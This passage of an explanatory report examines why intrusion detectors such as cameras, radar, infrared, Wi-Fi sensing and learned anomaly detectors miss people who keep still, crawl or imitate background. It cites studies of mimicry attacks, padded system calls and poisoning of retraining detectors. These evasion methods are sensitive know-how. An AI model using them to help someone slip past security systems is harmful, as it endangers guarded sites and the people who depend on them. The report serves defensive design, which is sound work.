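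Retraining evidently didn't remove the problem. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeats figures Bloomberg published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks at about 60% in good weather and 30% in snow. Those figures don't explain the remaining difference. Snow may have been rare in the training images, but it also covers edges and markings that a model would need no matter how much snow it had seen.

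Maven also detected some hidden people. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, describes a US raid in which an early algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of the system's detections at the time were wrong. A low detection threshold could explain both facts, because a detector that marks many things will sometimes mark one that people missed.

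### Misses that more varied data would not cure

As with the robot in the traffic circle, a miss can also come from too few pixels, a threshold that is too high, or a sensor that doesn't record the difference between a person and the background. Training on more behaviours would do little to fix any of these problems.

Venkat and Anjali's own drone footage contains both a shortage of pixels and a training problem. A camera pointing straight down filmed a person walking along a trail. They ran a standard detector, trained on the mountain images, in several ways: on the whole frame after shrinking it to a sixth of its width, for example, and on 24 tiles at full resolution. The table gives the share of frames in which the walker was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates:

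| Height of the drone | Whole frame, shrunk | Tiles at full resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 117.5 m | 1.8% | 91.7% |
| 9.3 m | 69.2% | 3.8% |

When the walker was 117.5 metres away, shrinking the frame made him too small for the detector to recognise. Using full resolution fixed this without any new training. At 9.3 metres, full resolution made detection worse. He was probably much larger than the people in the mountain images the detector had learned from, and shrinking the frame brought him closer to their size.

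Tile edges may have cut through the walker in some frames, but the detector also did badly without tiles, reaching only 17.3% on the whole frame at twice the shrunken width. A version trained on everyday photographs reached 88.5% at this height, so the images contained enough information to detect the walker. These results come from one person in red clothing on bright gravel, with 109 frames at the greater height and 52 at the lower.

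The same team filmed a person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes from heights of 60 to 117 metres. No detector they tried ranked the person among its 16 strongest candidates in more than 7.5% of frames. For a person in a bright vest, the best figures were 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres, so at those heights the image probably had enough pixels to detect a person. Venkat and Anjali could not tell whether the earth-coloured clothes blended into the ground too well for any detector, or whether the training images contained too few people dressed that way. Pose and cover also changed from clip to clip.

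Distance alone can remove most of the lidar data on a person. In the recordings by Kramer and colleagues, a person 5 to 10 metres away returned 135 points on average, and a person 25 to 30 metres away returned nine. Nine points may fit a crouching person, a bush or a rubbish bin equally well, whatever the model has learned. PaintFusion scored 18.4 on lying people and 68.0 on walkers even before the team removed lying people from its training data. Those examples may have been too rare, or a low shape close to the ground may be harder to detect.

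People lying down are sometimes easy to detect. In *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026), a camera detector trained on a collection of indoor images found 98% of people in normal poses and 96% of people in abnormal ones, such as lying or sitting on the floor. Pose made little difference in this test, but the test included only 360 people, and its images came from the same collection as the training images, which favoured the detector.

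Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pose from that of size. They rendered 200 construction scenes with the same people in the same places, first standing and then in poses from their collection, many of them low. Changing the poses reduced the share of people their detector found by about 17 percentage points.

Crouching people are also shorter in the image, so the team repeated the comparison with heights matched, using 130 people who were not much hidden by other people or cut off by the edge of the image. The gap in this group was 29 points without matching, 18 when the team shrank the standing figures, and 25 when it enlarged the posed ones. Height in pixels therefore accounted for roughly a seventh to two-fifths of the gap.

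Narrow training could explain the rest, but so could a less recognisable outline or limbs that hide one another. A second detector with much broader training also found fewer of the posed people, though in the smaller group the difference could have been due to chance.

Lowering the alarm threshold is a practical remedy only for intruders who already score well above harmless events. In the earlier bell-curve example, a site could catch the intruder who moved like an animal 95% of the time by lowering its threshold from 2.3 to about 0.36. But then 36% of harmless events would raise an alarm, or about 360 a day at a site with 1,000 such events daily.

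### An experiment that separates the causes

To find out why a detector misses crawlers, an experimenter needs recordings of the same people walking and crawling over the same ground, at the same distances and in the same light. The experimenter also needs the detector's raw scores as well as its alarms, in order to try every threshold afterwards and plot the probability of detection against the nuisance alarm rate, separately for walkers and crawlers. The threshold was the problem if a slightly lower one detects the crawlers at a tolerable nuisance alarm rate.

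Shrinking the images of walkers until they cover as few pixels as the crawlers would test whether resolution explains the gap. If the detector then misses the walkers just as often, it missed the crawlers because they covered too few pixels. Matching the walkers' contrast with the background to that of the crawlers would show how much of the gap comes from clothing or temperature.

To test whether narrow training causes the model to miss crawlers, an experimenter can retrain two copies of it. One copy gets additional examples of crawling and the other gets the same number of additional examples of walking, which separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. The experimenter then tests both copies on new people at a new site, with thresholds set to give the same nuisance alarm rate. If only the first copy improves at detecting crawlers, narrow training was at least part of the cause.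 If neither improves, the sensor may not be recording enough to tell a crawler from an animal. The experimenter can roughly check this by asking people to find the crawlers in the raw recordings.

Kramer and colleagues ran part of this experiment in reverse by removing examples of people lying down from the training data. They had no comparison version that lost an equal number of other examples, but scores on walkers barely changed for most detectors, so the smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain their results. At the ReKon barrier, the engineers in effect ran the retraining test twice. After they added artificial examples, the system detected the belly crawls it had been missing, which suggests a gap in the training data, but it still missed cuts to the fence, which suggests a limit of the sensor.

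The causes can also combine, so the experiment has to cover several distances. Retraining might let a camera detect people crawling at 20 metres but not at 100, where they cover only a few pixels. That site would need the new training data and either a closer camera or a longer lens.

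## Why can stillness or slow movement defeat a motion sensor?

A person can also disappear from the data before any trained model receives it. Engineers often build sensors that register change and ignore whatever stays constant, which removes most clutter with little computation and no training examples. Engineers are still developing such methods. *Real Time Motion Detection in Video Inspired by Photonic Time Stretch* (2026), for example, presents one that keeps the changing parts of a video, such as parcels on a conveyor belt, and suppresses the rest. Someone who keeps still, or moves slowly enough, changes the signal so little that this processing removes them too.

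### Passive infrared

The Missoula Technology and Development Center's *Electronic Physical Security Toolbox*, a US Forest Service guide, describes the usual design of a passive infrared sensor. A lens or a set of mirrors divides the view into separate finger-shaped zones. Most models have two sensing elements and respond to the difference between their signals. Warming air affects both elements equally, so the difference stays near zero, but when a person walks through a zone, one element detects the extra heat before the other and the difference swings up and down.

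If the person stops, the heat reaching the elements becomes constant and the swings fade. Machine Design's *Sensor Sense* gives heaters and lights as examples of hot objects that the circuit ignores because they don't move, and a motionless person is much like them. A very slow walker produces the same swings over a longer time, which makes them harder to distinguish from a gradual change in temperature.

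Many wildlife camera traps rely on such sensors, and researchers have measured how much they miss. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* (2015) compared these cameras with others that took pictures at regular intervals. The triggered cameras missed up to 68% of verified animal activity. The researchers couldn't establish why, and stillness is only one possible cause, since the sensor also needs a temperature difference between the animal and its surroundings. But *A Structured Review of Fixed and Multimodal Sensing Techniques for Bat Monitoring* (2025) lists stationary animals among those that often go undetected.

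### Doppler radar

A radar that measures the Doppler shift can separate a moving person from a wall even when the wall's echo is much stronger. The shift is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the target's speed towards or away from the antenna and λ is the wavelength. The 2 appears because movement changes the length of both the outward and the return path. A 10 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3 cm, and a 60 GHz radar, a type common in indoor research, has one of 5 mm:

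| Speed towards the radar | Shift at 10 GHz | Shift at 60 GHz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 67 Hz | 400 Hz |
| 10 cm/s | 6.7 Hz | 40 Hz |
| 1 cm/s | 0.7 Hz | 4 Hz |

The radar has to observe a target for roughly 1/f seconds to distinguish a shift of f from no shift. In that time the target moves half a wavelength, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 10 GHz and 1 cm/s. Observing for longer would reveal slower targets if the clutter were still, but outdoors, branches and grass sway, so their echoes spread over a band of small shifts around zero. A filter that removes this band also removes the echo of anyone moving slowly enough for their shift to fall inside it.

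Indoor radars can also miss a target that slows down or pauses. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Clutter Mitigation in Indoor Radar Sensors Using Sensor Fusion Technology* that the target's Doppler signature then becomes indistinguishable from that of static clutter, such as walls and furniture, and the standard filters may remove it.

A Doppler sensor measures only the part of a person's movement along its line of sight. If the person walks at speed s and at an angle φ to that line, the measured speed is v = s × cos φ, which falls to zero when they cross at a right angle. Passive infrared sensors, by contrast, respond best to someone crossing their zones.

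A walking person's limbs are harder to hide than the person's average speed suggests. Each foot is on the ground at least half the time, so it has to swing forward at least twice as fast as the body's average speed. The foot's Doppler shift is therefore at least twice what the formula gives for the whole body, although its echo is weaker.

### Vehicles that stop

This problem is harder for airborne military radars that detect moving vehicles, because the aircraft's own movement gives the ground a Doppler shift. Engineers call the limit the minimum detectable velocity, which is the lowest speed along the line of sight at which the radar can separate a target from the ground. *GMTI Radar Minimum Detectable Velocity* (Richards, 2011) derives it for radars with a single receiving channel.

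Suppose the aircraft flies at speed V and points its beam sideways. The beam has a width β, so it covers some ground slightly ahead of the aircraft and some slightly behind. The aircraft approaches the ground at the front edge of the beam at a speed of V × sin(β/2), and recedes from the ground at the back edge equally fast. Stationary ground therefore produces every shift between those two values, and a vehicle has to exceed them to stand out:

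minimum detectable velocity = V × sin(β/2)

For an aircraft flying at 200 m/s with a beam 2 degrees wide, this gives 3.5 m/s, or about 13 km/h. A person on foot or a truck in a queue is too slow to detect. A truck driving at 60 km/h also goes undetected if its road runs within about 12 degrees of a right angle to the line of sight (ignoring the downward angle of the beam). Richards stresses that a fast vehicle can be undetectable because of its direction.

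The formula gives designers few ways to improve the radar. The antenna largely fixes the beam's width, so the practical remedy is to fly more slowly. Radars with several receiving channels can cancel some of the ground's echo, and the US Naval Research Laboratory studied one way to do this in *An Investigation of Space-Time Adaptive Processing with Regard to Minimum Detectable Velocity*. Sandia's *On minimum detectable velocity* (2019) warns that a single figure often can't describe a radar's performance under all operating conditions.

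A stopped vehicle has no speed to detect, so none of these improvements helps find it. An imaging radar can still map it, but can distinguish it from rocks and buildings only by its shape or brightness.

### The sleeping person

A video detector that uses a background model loses still people gradually, as its running average of the scene absorbs them. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 100 and a person with a brightness of 140 stops in front of it. Each new image closes a fraction a of the gap between the estimate and the person, so after n images the remaining contrast is

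40 × (1 − a)^n

With a = 0.01, the contrast halves every 69 images, or about every 2.8 seconds at 25 images a second. If the detector counts a pixel as foreground only when the difference exceeds 10, it loses the person after 5.5 seconds. Doubling the person's contrast with the wall delays this by only 2.8 seconds.

If *a* is ten times smaller, the 2.8 seconds becomes 28 seconds. But the detector also takes ten times as long to adjust when a cloud covers the sun or somebody parks a car, and it may raise nuisance alarms in the meantime.

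Researchers call this the "sleeping person" problem, a name that goes back to *Wallflower* (Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, 1999), which compared its own system for maintaining a background model with eight others. A later review, *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), uses the broader term "sleeping foreground object" and notes that some applications need the background to absorb motionless objects while others must prevent it. A perimeter camera should absorb a fallen branch but not a person lying next to it, yet the running average applies the same rule to both.

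Slow movement has a similar effect. In a study of traffic cameras, *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (Friedman and Russell, 1997) defines a vehicle as slow when the time it takes to pass is no longer negligible compared with 1/a images, which is 100 images, or 4 seconds, when a = 0.01. In slow traffic, the vehicles corrupt the background estimate and detection "fails completely".

A slow-moving person remains partly detectable because the front of the body keeps covering new background. In the example above, each newly covered pixel stays in the foreground for 5.5 seconds. At 1 cm/s, that leaves a foreground strip about 5.5 cm wide along the leading edge of the body. A similar strip forms behind the person, where the camera now sees the wall but the background estimate still contains the person. Software that groups pixels into candidate objects may discard strips this thin as noise,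 and even if they reached a trained model, they would look little like a person.

One early remedy was to update the background only with pixels the detector had not classified as moving. Friedman and Russell found that this works reasonably well but becomes unstable in very slow traffic, because each misclassified pixel distorts the background and causes more mistakes. They instead described each pixel with separate distributions for road, shadow and vehicle, and updated each according to how well it fitted the new image. They wrote that this handled slow vehicles perfectly, but their published evidence was an example image, and they had only begun to test whether it improved vehicle detection.

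Descendants of that method are now standard, and they still treat people who stop moving as part of the background. In *Smart Surveillance*, Alve and Siddique (2024) ran one called MOG2 on video of a person standing at a table for 27 seconds. The system recorded only when it detected something, and it stored 74% of the event.

### Trained models behind a motion gate

Designers often place a motion detector in front of a trained model to save computing. On the processor that Alve and Siddique used, comparing successive images took 0.9 milliseconds per image and running the trained model took 78.7. With such a motion gate, the model examines an image only if something in it has changed. The chance of detecting a person is then

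P(detection) = P(gate opens) × P(model recognises the person, given that the gate opened)

If a slow walker triggers the motion gate 20% of the time and the model recognises 99% of the people passed to it, the system detects that walker 19.8% of the time. A better model could raise that to at most 20%.

Alve and Siddique compared gated and ungated systems on seven clips from fixed cameras, containing 27 events with people or vehicles. They counted an event as captured if the system stored at least 90% of it:

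| What triggers recording | Event images stored | Events captured | Computing time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of successive images | 93.6% | 22 of 27 | 0.9 ms |
| The same comparison as a gate, then the model | 93.6% | 22 of 27 | 44.8 ms |
| MOG2 background model | 97.6% | 26 of 27 | 7.9 ms |
| MOG2 as a gate, then the model | 97.6% | 26 of 27 | 63.8 ms |
| Model alone, on every eighth image | 99.7% | 26 of 27 | 9.8 ms |

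Adding the trained model behind either gate reduced the amount of empty footage stored, as intended, but recovered nothing the gate had missed. Running the model on every eighth image without a gate used less computation than either gated system, because the gates opened on more than half of the images.

The differences in this test are small because most of the people in it were moving normally. We also can't tell from seven clips of everyday scenes how often a gate would miss someone trying to keep still. Each gate scored the same with and without the model, which is more informative because the system's design would produce that result with any clips.

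Testers can also overlook a gate's misses if they evaluate the model only on clips that the gate stored. They then measure the 99% in the example above, which excludes the people who didn't trigger the gate.

Training data can have the same gap. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a project in North Carolina that collected 2.2 million wildlife images, all from cameras triggered by moving heat. A model trained on them has no examples of animals that failed to trigger a camera. Researchers who start from continuous video may reproduce this gap. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) imitates a camera trap by starting a burst of four images when an animal enters the scene.

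This gap probably matters less than the gate itself for a model that examines single images, because many animals stop after triggering the camera and so appear still in some of the burst images. The gap could matter more for a model that learns from movement, because almost every example of an animal would begin with enough movement to open the gate.

### Still people in recent radar and Wi-Fi tests

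Nobody keeps perfectly still, and a sensitive enough radar can detect breathing. *mmCounter* (Toha, Lu and Nirjon, 2025) reports that body surfaces move by more than a centimetre in total during a three-second breath in. That is about a third of a centimetre per second, which shifts a 60 GHz echo by about 1.3 Hz and a 10 GHz echo by 0.2 Hz. Clutter filters remove the most signal at these low frequencies.

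In *Lightweight Range–Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection*, Trinh and Shaker (2026) tested how well radar detects nearly still people. They used a wall-mounted 60 GHz radar to record three people standing, sitting and lying down in a room at a care facility. A standard detector, which compares each point on the radar's map with the average around it, located them in 51% to 68% of images, depending on the person. A variant less affected by outliers located them in 68% to 80%. (The paper prints lower averages for the third person, but they don't match its figures for each posture.) Results were worst for people on a sofa, where the standard detector located one seated person in only 31% of images.

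Trinh and Shaker's own method, which keeps the brightest points on the map and reports the largest cluster among them, reached 92% to 95%. But every map has brightest points, so the method might also report a cluster in an empty room. The study gives no false-alarm rate. The result shows that the radar data contain enough information to locate a still person, which is easier than deciding whether anyone is there.

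Trinh, Creager and Shaker (2026), in *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection*, included empty rooms in their data. Their clutter filter subtracts a running average of the radar map, much as a video background model does. They then stretched the part of the map near zero speed to give later stages more detail about tiny movements. With the threshold set to give false detections in 1% of empty-room images, the stretching raised the share of occupied images detected from 64% to 92%. A simpler map of distance and speed, without the angle, had already reached 83%, so part of the gain only made up for a weak baseline.

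Even a 1% false detection rate is high for an alarm, because the radar produces ten images a second and would give 8,640 false detections a day in an empty room unless later processing combined them.

Trained models did better, especially when given one second of data at a time. Trinh and colleagues trained a model on one person and tested it on three others in the same room. It correctly classified 96.5% to 97.7% of the one-second sequences with ordinary processing and at least 99.4% with the stretched map. A learned sensor can therefore detect still people well if its designers preserve the faint signal and train it on people who are still. These tests were done indoors, covered less than 10 metres, and involved nobody trying to hide.

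Systems that detect still people can perform much worse in a new room. Toha and colleagues counted people standing close together by separating their breathing signals. Their system scored 87% in familiar rooms and 60% in a new one, on a measure that accounts for both missed people and false detections. When they instead trained a large model directly on the radar data, it found 25% of the still people. They compare this with 69% in another team's study of moving people, although that study used a different radar and setting.

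Wi-Fi sensing, which detects people by how they disturb radio links, also picks up movement better than presence. *Ghostline* (Cochinescu, Moldovanu and Constantin, 2026) tracked one walker in one room with six small Wi-Fi boards and a router. The system has no trained model and compares each link with its own quietest moments in the last minute. It had a track in 94% of updates while the person walked freely. When the person stood beside each of the seven radios for 15 seconds, the system lost them within seconds and had a track at only four of the stops.

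Wi-Fi systems designed to detect breathing do better at short range. *RapidPD* (2025) reports detecting more than 99% of people and pets inside a car from one second of data. Distance quickly weakens the signal. In *SA-WiSense* (2025), three methods of measuring a person's breathing all worked well at 6 metres. At 8 metres, one barely worked, another was right less than 60% of the time, and the paper's new method was right 91% of the time. An outdoor perimeter has longer distances and moving vegetation, so these indoor results are probably close to the best case for detecting an intruder who keeps still.

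### What stillness costs the intruder

Stillness alone hides an intruder only until they move, so it can't get them across a perimeter. They also have to arrive before the background model can absorb them, and may raise an alarm on the way. When they leave, the model detects both the person and the patch of background they had been covering, which researchers call a "ghost". An intruder could also try to shift a detector's baseline deliberately.

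Moving slowly avoids some of this but takes much longer. Crossing 30 metres of open ground takes about 21 seconds at a normal walk, 10 minutes at 5 cm/s and 50 minutes at 1 cm/s. If a guard passes every half hour, at times the intruder doesn't know, the chance that the guard passes during the crossing is about 1% at a normal walk, 33% at 5 cm/s and 100% at 1 cm/s.

A model that searches single images for people doesn't need them to move. If it checked every eighth image at about 12 images a second, as Alve and Siddique did, it would have some 900 chances to detect someone during the ten-minute crossing. But those chances are not independent, because whatever causes a miss in one image can persist in the next, as it probably did for the Marines' robot. In Alve and Siddique's test, the model missed a car seen from directly above for the whole four seconds it was in view.

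Clothing that matches the ground can cause the same kind of persistent miss. Venkat and Anjali's detectors mostly failed to find the person in earth-coloured clothes from a drone, and that person was also keeping still. Movement would have given a motion sensor something to register, and it helps human observers too. The University of Rochester's *Why can we see moving objects against their backgrounds?* (2019) notes that camouflaged animals become easier to detect once they start to move. An intruder who relies on camouflage therefore has a reason to move slowly, but doing so means spending longer in front of any detector that the camouflage doesn't work against.

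## Can an intruder pass as background?

An intruder who has to move in front of a sensor can try mimicry, which means producing a signal like those the detector ignores. Unlike someone who keeps still, a mimic produces a clear signal, but the trained model classifies it as an animal, wind or some other harmless event. The Marine who approached DARPA's robot dressed as a fir tree probably used mimicry.

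### Mimicry as a constrained choice

Call the set of behaviours that achieve the intruder's goal M, and the set that the detector accepts without raising an alarm A. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the condition for mimicry. It is possible if and only if at least one behaviour belongs to both sets:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

If s(b) is the detector's score for a behaviour b and T is its threshold, the mimic's best choice is the behaviour in M with the lowest score. The mimic evades detection if that score is no higher than T. In practice, scores vary between attempts, so a good choice improves the odds but doesn't guarantee success.

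Having to reach the goal greatly limits which background behaviours an intruder can mimic. Curling up in the grass like a sleeping fox may score very low, but it doesn't bring the intruder any closer to the door. Defenders can leave intruders fewer options by making the detector accept fewer behaviours, or by changing the site so that fewer behaviours reach the goal, for instance by adding a fence that an intruder has to climb.

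### Why fewer nuisance alarms can leave more room

In the earlier bell-curve example, a better detector gave ordinary intruders higher scores. A site that buys that detector can raise its threshold from 2.3 to 3.7 and remove 99% of its nuisance alarms, while the published probability of detection stays at 95%.

But if an intruder who imitates an animal still scores around 2, his chance of getting through rises from 63% to 96%.

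An intruder can also imitate the background less closely with the new detector. To have a 90% chance of evading detection, an intruder needs an average score about 1.3 below the threshold. That average is about 1.0 with the old detector and 2.4 with the new one.

This result depends on the new detector giving mimics the same scores as before. If the improvement comes from information that separates mimics from animals, their scores rise too, and the site gains on both counts. The site can tell which has happened only by testing the detector on people who behave like animals.

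### Hiding an attack among ordinary system calls

Computer security researchers studied mimicry in detail more than twenty years ago, and their experiments are easier to measure than those involving physical intrusion. A host intrusion detection system monitors the programs on one computer. Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file. Wagner and Soto chose a detector called pH, which learned the sequences of six calls that a program makes in normal use and counted any unfamiliar ones.

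Researchers trained pH on a file-transfer server for two days and confirmed that it detected a published attack. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that pH would accept. Nearly every type of system call can be made in a way that has no effect, so the program could pad the attack with such calls.

The first search found nothing because three kinds of call in the attack never appeared in the server's normal behaviour, so padding couldn't hide them. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to do its damage using only calls that the server normally made. This time the search found a sequence of about 135 calls that contained no unfamiliar runs. Eight of those calls carried out the attack. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't have helped, because there were no unfamiliar runs to count.

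The experiment shows that mimicry was possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned database without running it as a working attack, and they tested one attack on one program with one detector. They also assumed the attacker knew how the detector worked and could approximate its database.

They also noted that nearly all detectors of the time ignored the details of a call, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. A physical equivalent would be a sensor that registers a gate opening but not who came through it.

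### Blending in with network traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar attempt against PAYL, a detector that inspects network traffic. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets and gives high scores to packets with unusual frequencies. Web traffic consists mainly of printable characters and attack code doesn't, so PAYL easily detected the original attack. The researchers re-encoded the attack using bytes common in normal traffic and added padding until its frequencies almost matched those PAYL had learned.

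Padding takes up space, so a closer match meant spreading the attack over more packets. The table shows how many packets the attack needed to evade the simpler version of PAYL:

| Normal packets that raise an alarm | Packets of 418 bytes | Packets of 730 bytes | Packets of 1,460 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

This measurement shows the same effect as the bell-curve example. When the operator allows fewer false alarms, the threshold rises and a rougher imitation can pass. But even when one normal packet in ten raised an alarm, a rate that would make the detector useless, the attack still got through by using more packets.

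A more detailed version of PAYL, which recorded pairs of bytes, did only slightly better. It gave the attacks higher scores, but it also needed much higher thresholds to limit false alarms. Fogla and colleagues proved that matching the byte pairs perfectly is computationally very hard in general. This offered little protection, because the attacker only has to score below the threshold, and a quick approximate method achieved that.

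### Moving the baseline

Some detectors keep learning after installation to follow gradual changes in what is normal. An intruder with enough time may be able to influence what they learn. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this on a detector that monitors the main links of a large computer network.

The detector used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It split the traffic on all links into a part that fitted these patterns and a remainder, and raised an alarm when the squared length of the remainder exceeded a limit. Every week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

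Before flooding one route with traffic, the attacker in the study added smaller, irregular amounts to it. The detector learned that traffic on this route varied a lot, so the flood fitted the learned patterns better and left a smaller remainder.

Without this poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the attacker added enough traffic for one week to raise the average load on the affected links by 10%, the miss rate rose to 28%, even though he could see only the traffic on his own link. Adding traffic gradually over several weeks worked better. When the attacker raised the load by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks, and the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week, the miss rate passed 70% in the same time.

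The results for gradual poisoning come from simulated traffic. The team had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. An earlier summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), also reported that letting the detector learn more patterns didn't protect it. Replacing its statistics with others that a minority of extreme values can't easily shift, such as the median, did help.

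BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the term "adversarial drift" for this slow shifting of a detector that retrains. It measured how much effort an attacker would need, starting from a worst case in which an insider could add to the training data.

A perimeter sensor that adjusts to its surroundings could have the same weakness. For example, a fence sensor might raise an alarm at a fixed multiple of the fence's normal fluctuation. If someone shook the fence a little more each week, so that the learned fluctuation grew by 5% a week, the alarm level would double in about 14 weeks. This is an extrapolation from network traffic. The physical version is riskier because the intruder has to visit the fence repeatedly, and a guard or another sensor may notice.

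### What researchers have found since

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a broader account of the difficulty, to explain why few sites relied on learned anomaly detectors despite many promising papers. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them, and that normal network traffic is extremely varied. An analyst has to investigate each alarm, so false ones waste time, and an alarm that only flags unusual activity doesn't show whether it is harmful. Researchers also had little realistic data for testing.

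Sommer and Paxson considered deliberate evasion a smaller problem at most sites, because it takes expertise and most attackers don't choose specific victims. That reasoning is weaker for a power station or a military base, where the intruder probably chose the target.

Later host detectors learn from a provenance graph, a record of which programs started which others and which files and connections they used. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that design choices in these systems still allowed mimicry. Its attacks insert harmless-looking structures around the malicious ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of host intrusion detection, cites a study in which mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing what the attack did. Small changes to commands also evaded many hand-written rules.

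Two newer detectors held up better against the attacks that Goyal and colleagues developed:

- The detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) scores three aspects of a program's activity and raises an alarm when at least four of seven votes agree. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage connections lowered its overall performance modestly but didn't hide the malicious activity.
- *ProvAgent* (2026) presents a detector that learns what each kind of program normally does. Harmless behaviour borrowed from a different kind of program then looks suspicious, and the detector's performance stayed stable.

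These results are encouraging, but both teams reused an existing attack. Attackers design mimicry to fool a particular detector, so the harder test is an attacker who knows the new detector and tailors the imitation to it. Wagner and Soto's first search also failed, but they succeeded after changing the attack.

*ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that industry is still reluctant to adopt provenance-based detectors, even though researchers have reported near-perfect accuracy. Sommer and Paxson's argument would lead us to expect such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove that their explanation is right.

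### People mistaken for animals, wind and moving objects

There is much less evidence on physical sensors, and most of it concerns accidental resemblance. At Sandia's ReKon barrier, for example, the trained model classified some belly crawls and brief fence cuts as background. The testers weren't trying to move like rabbits or match the wind, so those misses don't show how well a deliberate mimic would do.

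A mimic would face different problems with each type of sensor. The following is inferred from how the sensors work, not from trials. A seismic sensor picks up a walker's footsteps as regular impacts, about two a second. Many animals take a few steps and pause, so an irregular walk might make a person harder to classify, though the person would still weigh the same and walk on two feet.

Wind and rain usually disturb a long stretch of a fibre-optic cable at once, while a person disturbs a short one. Someone who crossed during a storm might be hard to detect, but that is closer to masking than mimicry, because the storm would hide the person's signal. The 5% nuisance alarm rate that Wang and colleagues report for their fibre system doesn't measure a mimic's chances, because a mimic benefits when the system mistakes an intruder for background.

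On radar, a crawling person doesn't show the swinging legs that identify a walker and may look more like an animal. Imitating foliage is harder because a branch sways around one place. Its distance from the radar hardly changes over a minute, but an intruder's distance has to change.

Neither the Marines' game nor the difficulties that Lohani and colleagues report with crawling and partly hidden people show how often deliberate imitation would work against video sensors.

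Imitating something to fool one sensor may make a person more conspicuous to another. A box doesn't look like a person on camera, but the person carrying it still has human footsteps. Fogla and colleagues suggested using several models with independent features, so that an attacker has to satisfy all or most of them at once.

### Operators who stop believing alarms

An alarm does nothing until somebody acts on it, so the operator is another filter that an intruder can get past:

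P(response) = P(alarm) × P(operator acts, given the alarm)

Operators learn from experience, much as a trained model does. If the last 300 alarms from one zone were foxes, an operator can reasonably expect another fox. An intruder can exploit this by deliberately setting off harmless alarms until the guards stop checking.

Nuisance alarms therefore affect the site twice, and the best threshold depends on who is coming. The next table returns to the original bell curves, with ordinary intruders scoring around 4 and a mimic around 2. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that operators act on 50% of alarms when there are ten a day, 90% when there is one a day, and 98% when there is about one every ten days:

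| Threshold | Operators act on | Response to an ordinary intruder | Response to a mimic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 50% of alarms | 48% | 19% |
| 3.1 | 90% of alarms | 74% | 12% |
| 3.7 | 98% of alarms | 60% | 4% |

The middle threshold is best against ordinary intruders because it spares the operators most of the nuisance alarms. Against the mimic, the lowest threshold is best, even when operators ignore half the alarms. Different assumptions about the operators could change this result, but a site that tunes its threshold only on ordinary intruders won't learn which threshold works best against the mimic.

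South Korea's military has published findings on two border crossings in which equipment detected a man but military personnel didn't respond properly. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam south and came ashore on the east coast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found that cameras had recorded him ten times and alarms had sounded twice, but the soldier on duty took them for false alarms. On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the border fence in the same region, going north. Cameras recorded him five times and the fence sensor raised an alarm. Soldiers went to check, saw nothing wrong with the fence and left. When others reviewed the video, they looked at the wrong few minutes because the recorder's clock was off.

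The findings attribute the failures to the soldiers' handling of the alarms, and none of them involves a learned model. Only the 2021 case closely fits habituation, and neither man is known to have imitated anything. Both cases show that an intrusion can go without an effective response even when the probability of detection is high.

The attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 is a weaker parallel. It was an open assault, in which no trained model had to mistake anyone for background. Hamas and its allies disabled cameras and remotely controlled guns along the Israeli barrier, then broke through it with explosives and bulldozers. The parallel is with the months before, when Hamas fighters trained near the barrier. Israeli soldiers who watched the cameras reported the training, but commanders treated it as routine. The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in 2025, found that senior officers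 had long assumed Hamas was deterred. Repeated rehearsals probably made the preparations look more normal, but that assumption would have encouraged commanders to see them as routine even without the repetition.

### What a mimic can't copy

At some point an intruder has to do something that harmless things don't do, such as climb a fence or head for a particular building. The clearest example is Wagner and Soto's first search, which failed because the attack needed calls that never occurred in normal use, and no padding could change that.

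Direction of travel can help physical sensors distinguish an intruder from an animal. An animal that moves 2 metres at a time, turning at random, ends up on average about 2 × √n metres from its starting point after n moves. It would take about 625 moves to get 50 metres away, while a person walking straight there needs 25. An intruder who imitated the animal's wandering would spend 25 times as long in view and might end up on the wrong side of the field. If he keeps drifting towards the building, a tracker that follows him for long enough can detect the drift. Russell and Stern's method of combining sensors to pick out purposeful movement relies on this kind of difference.

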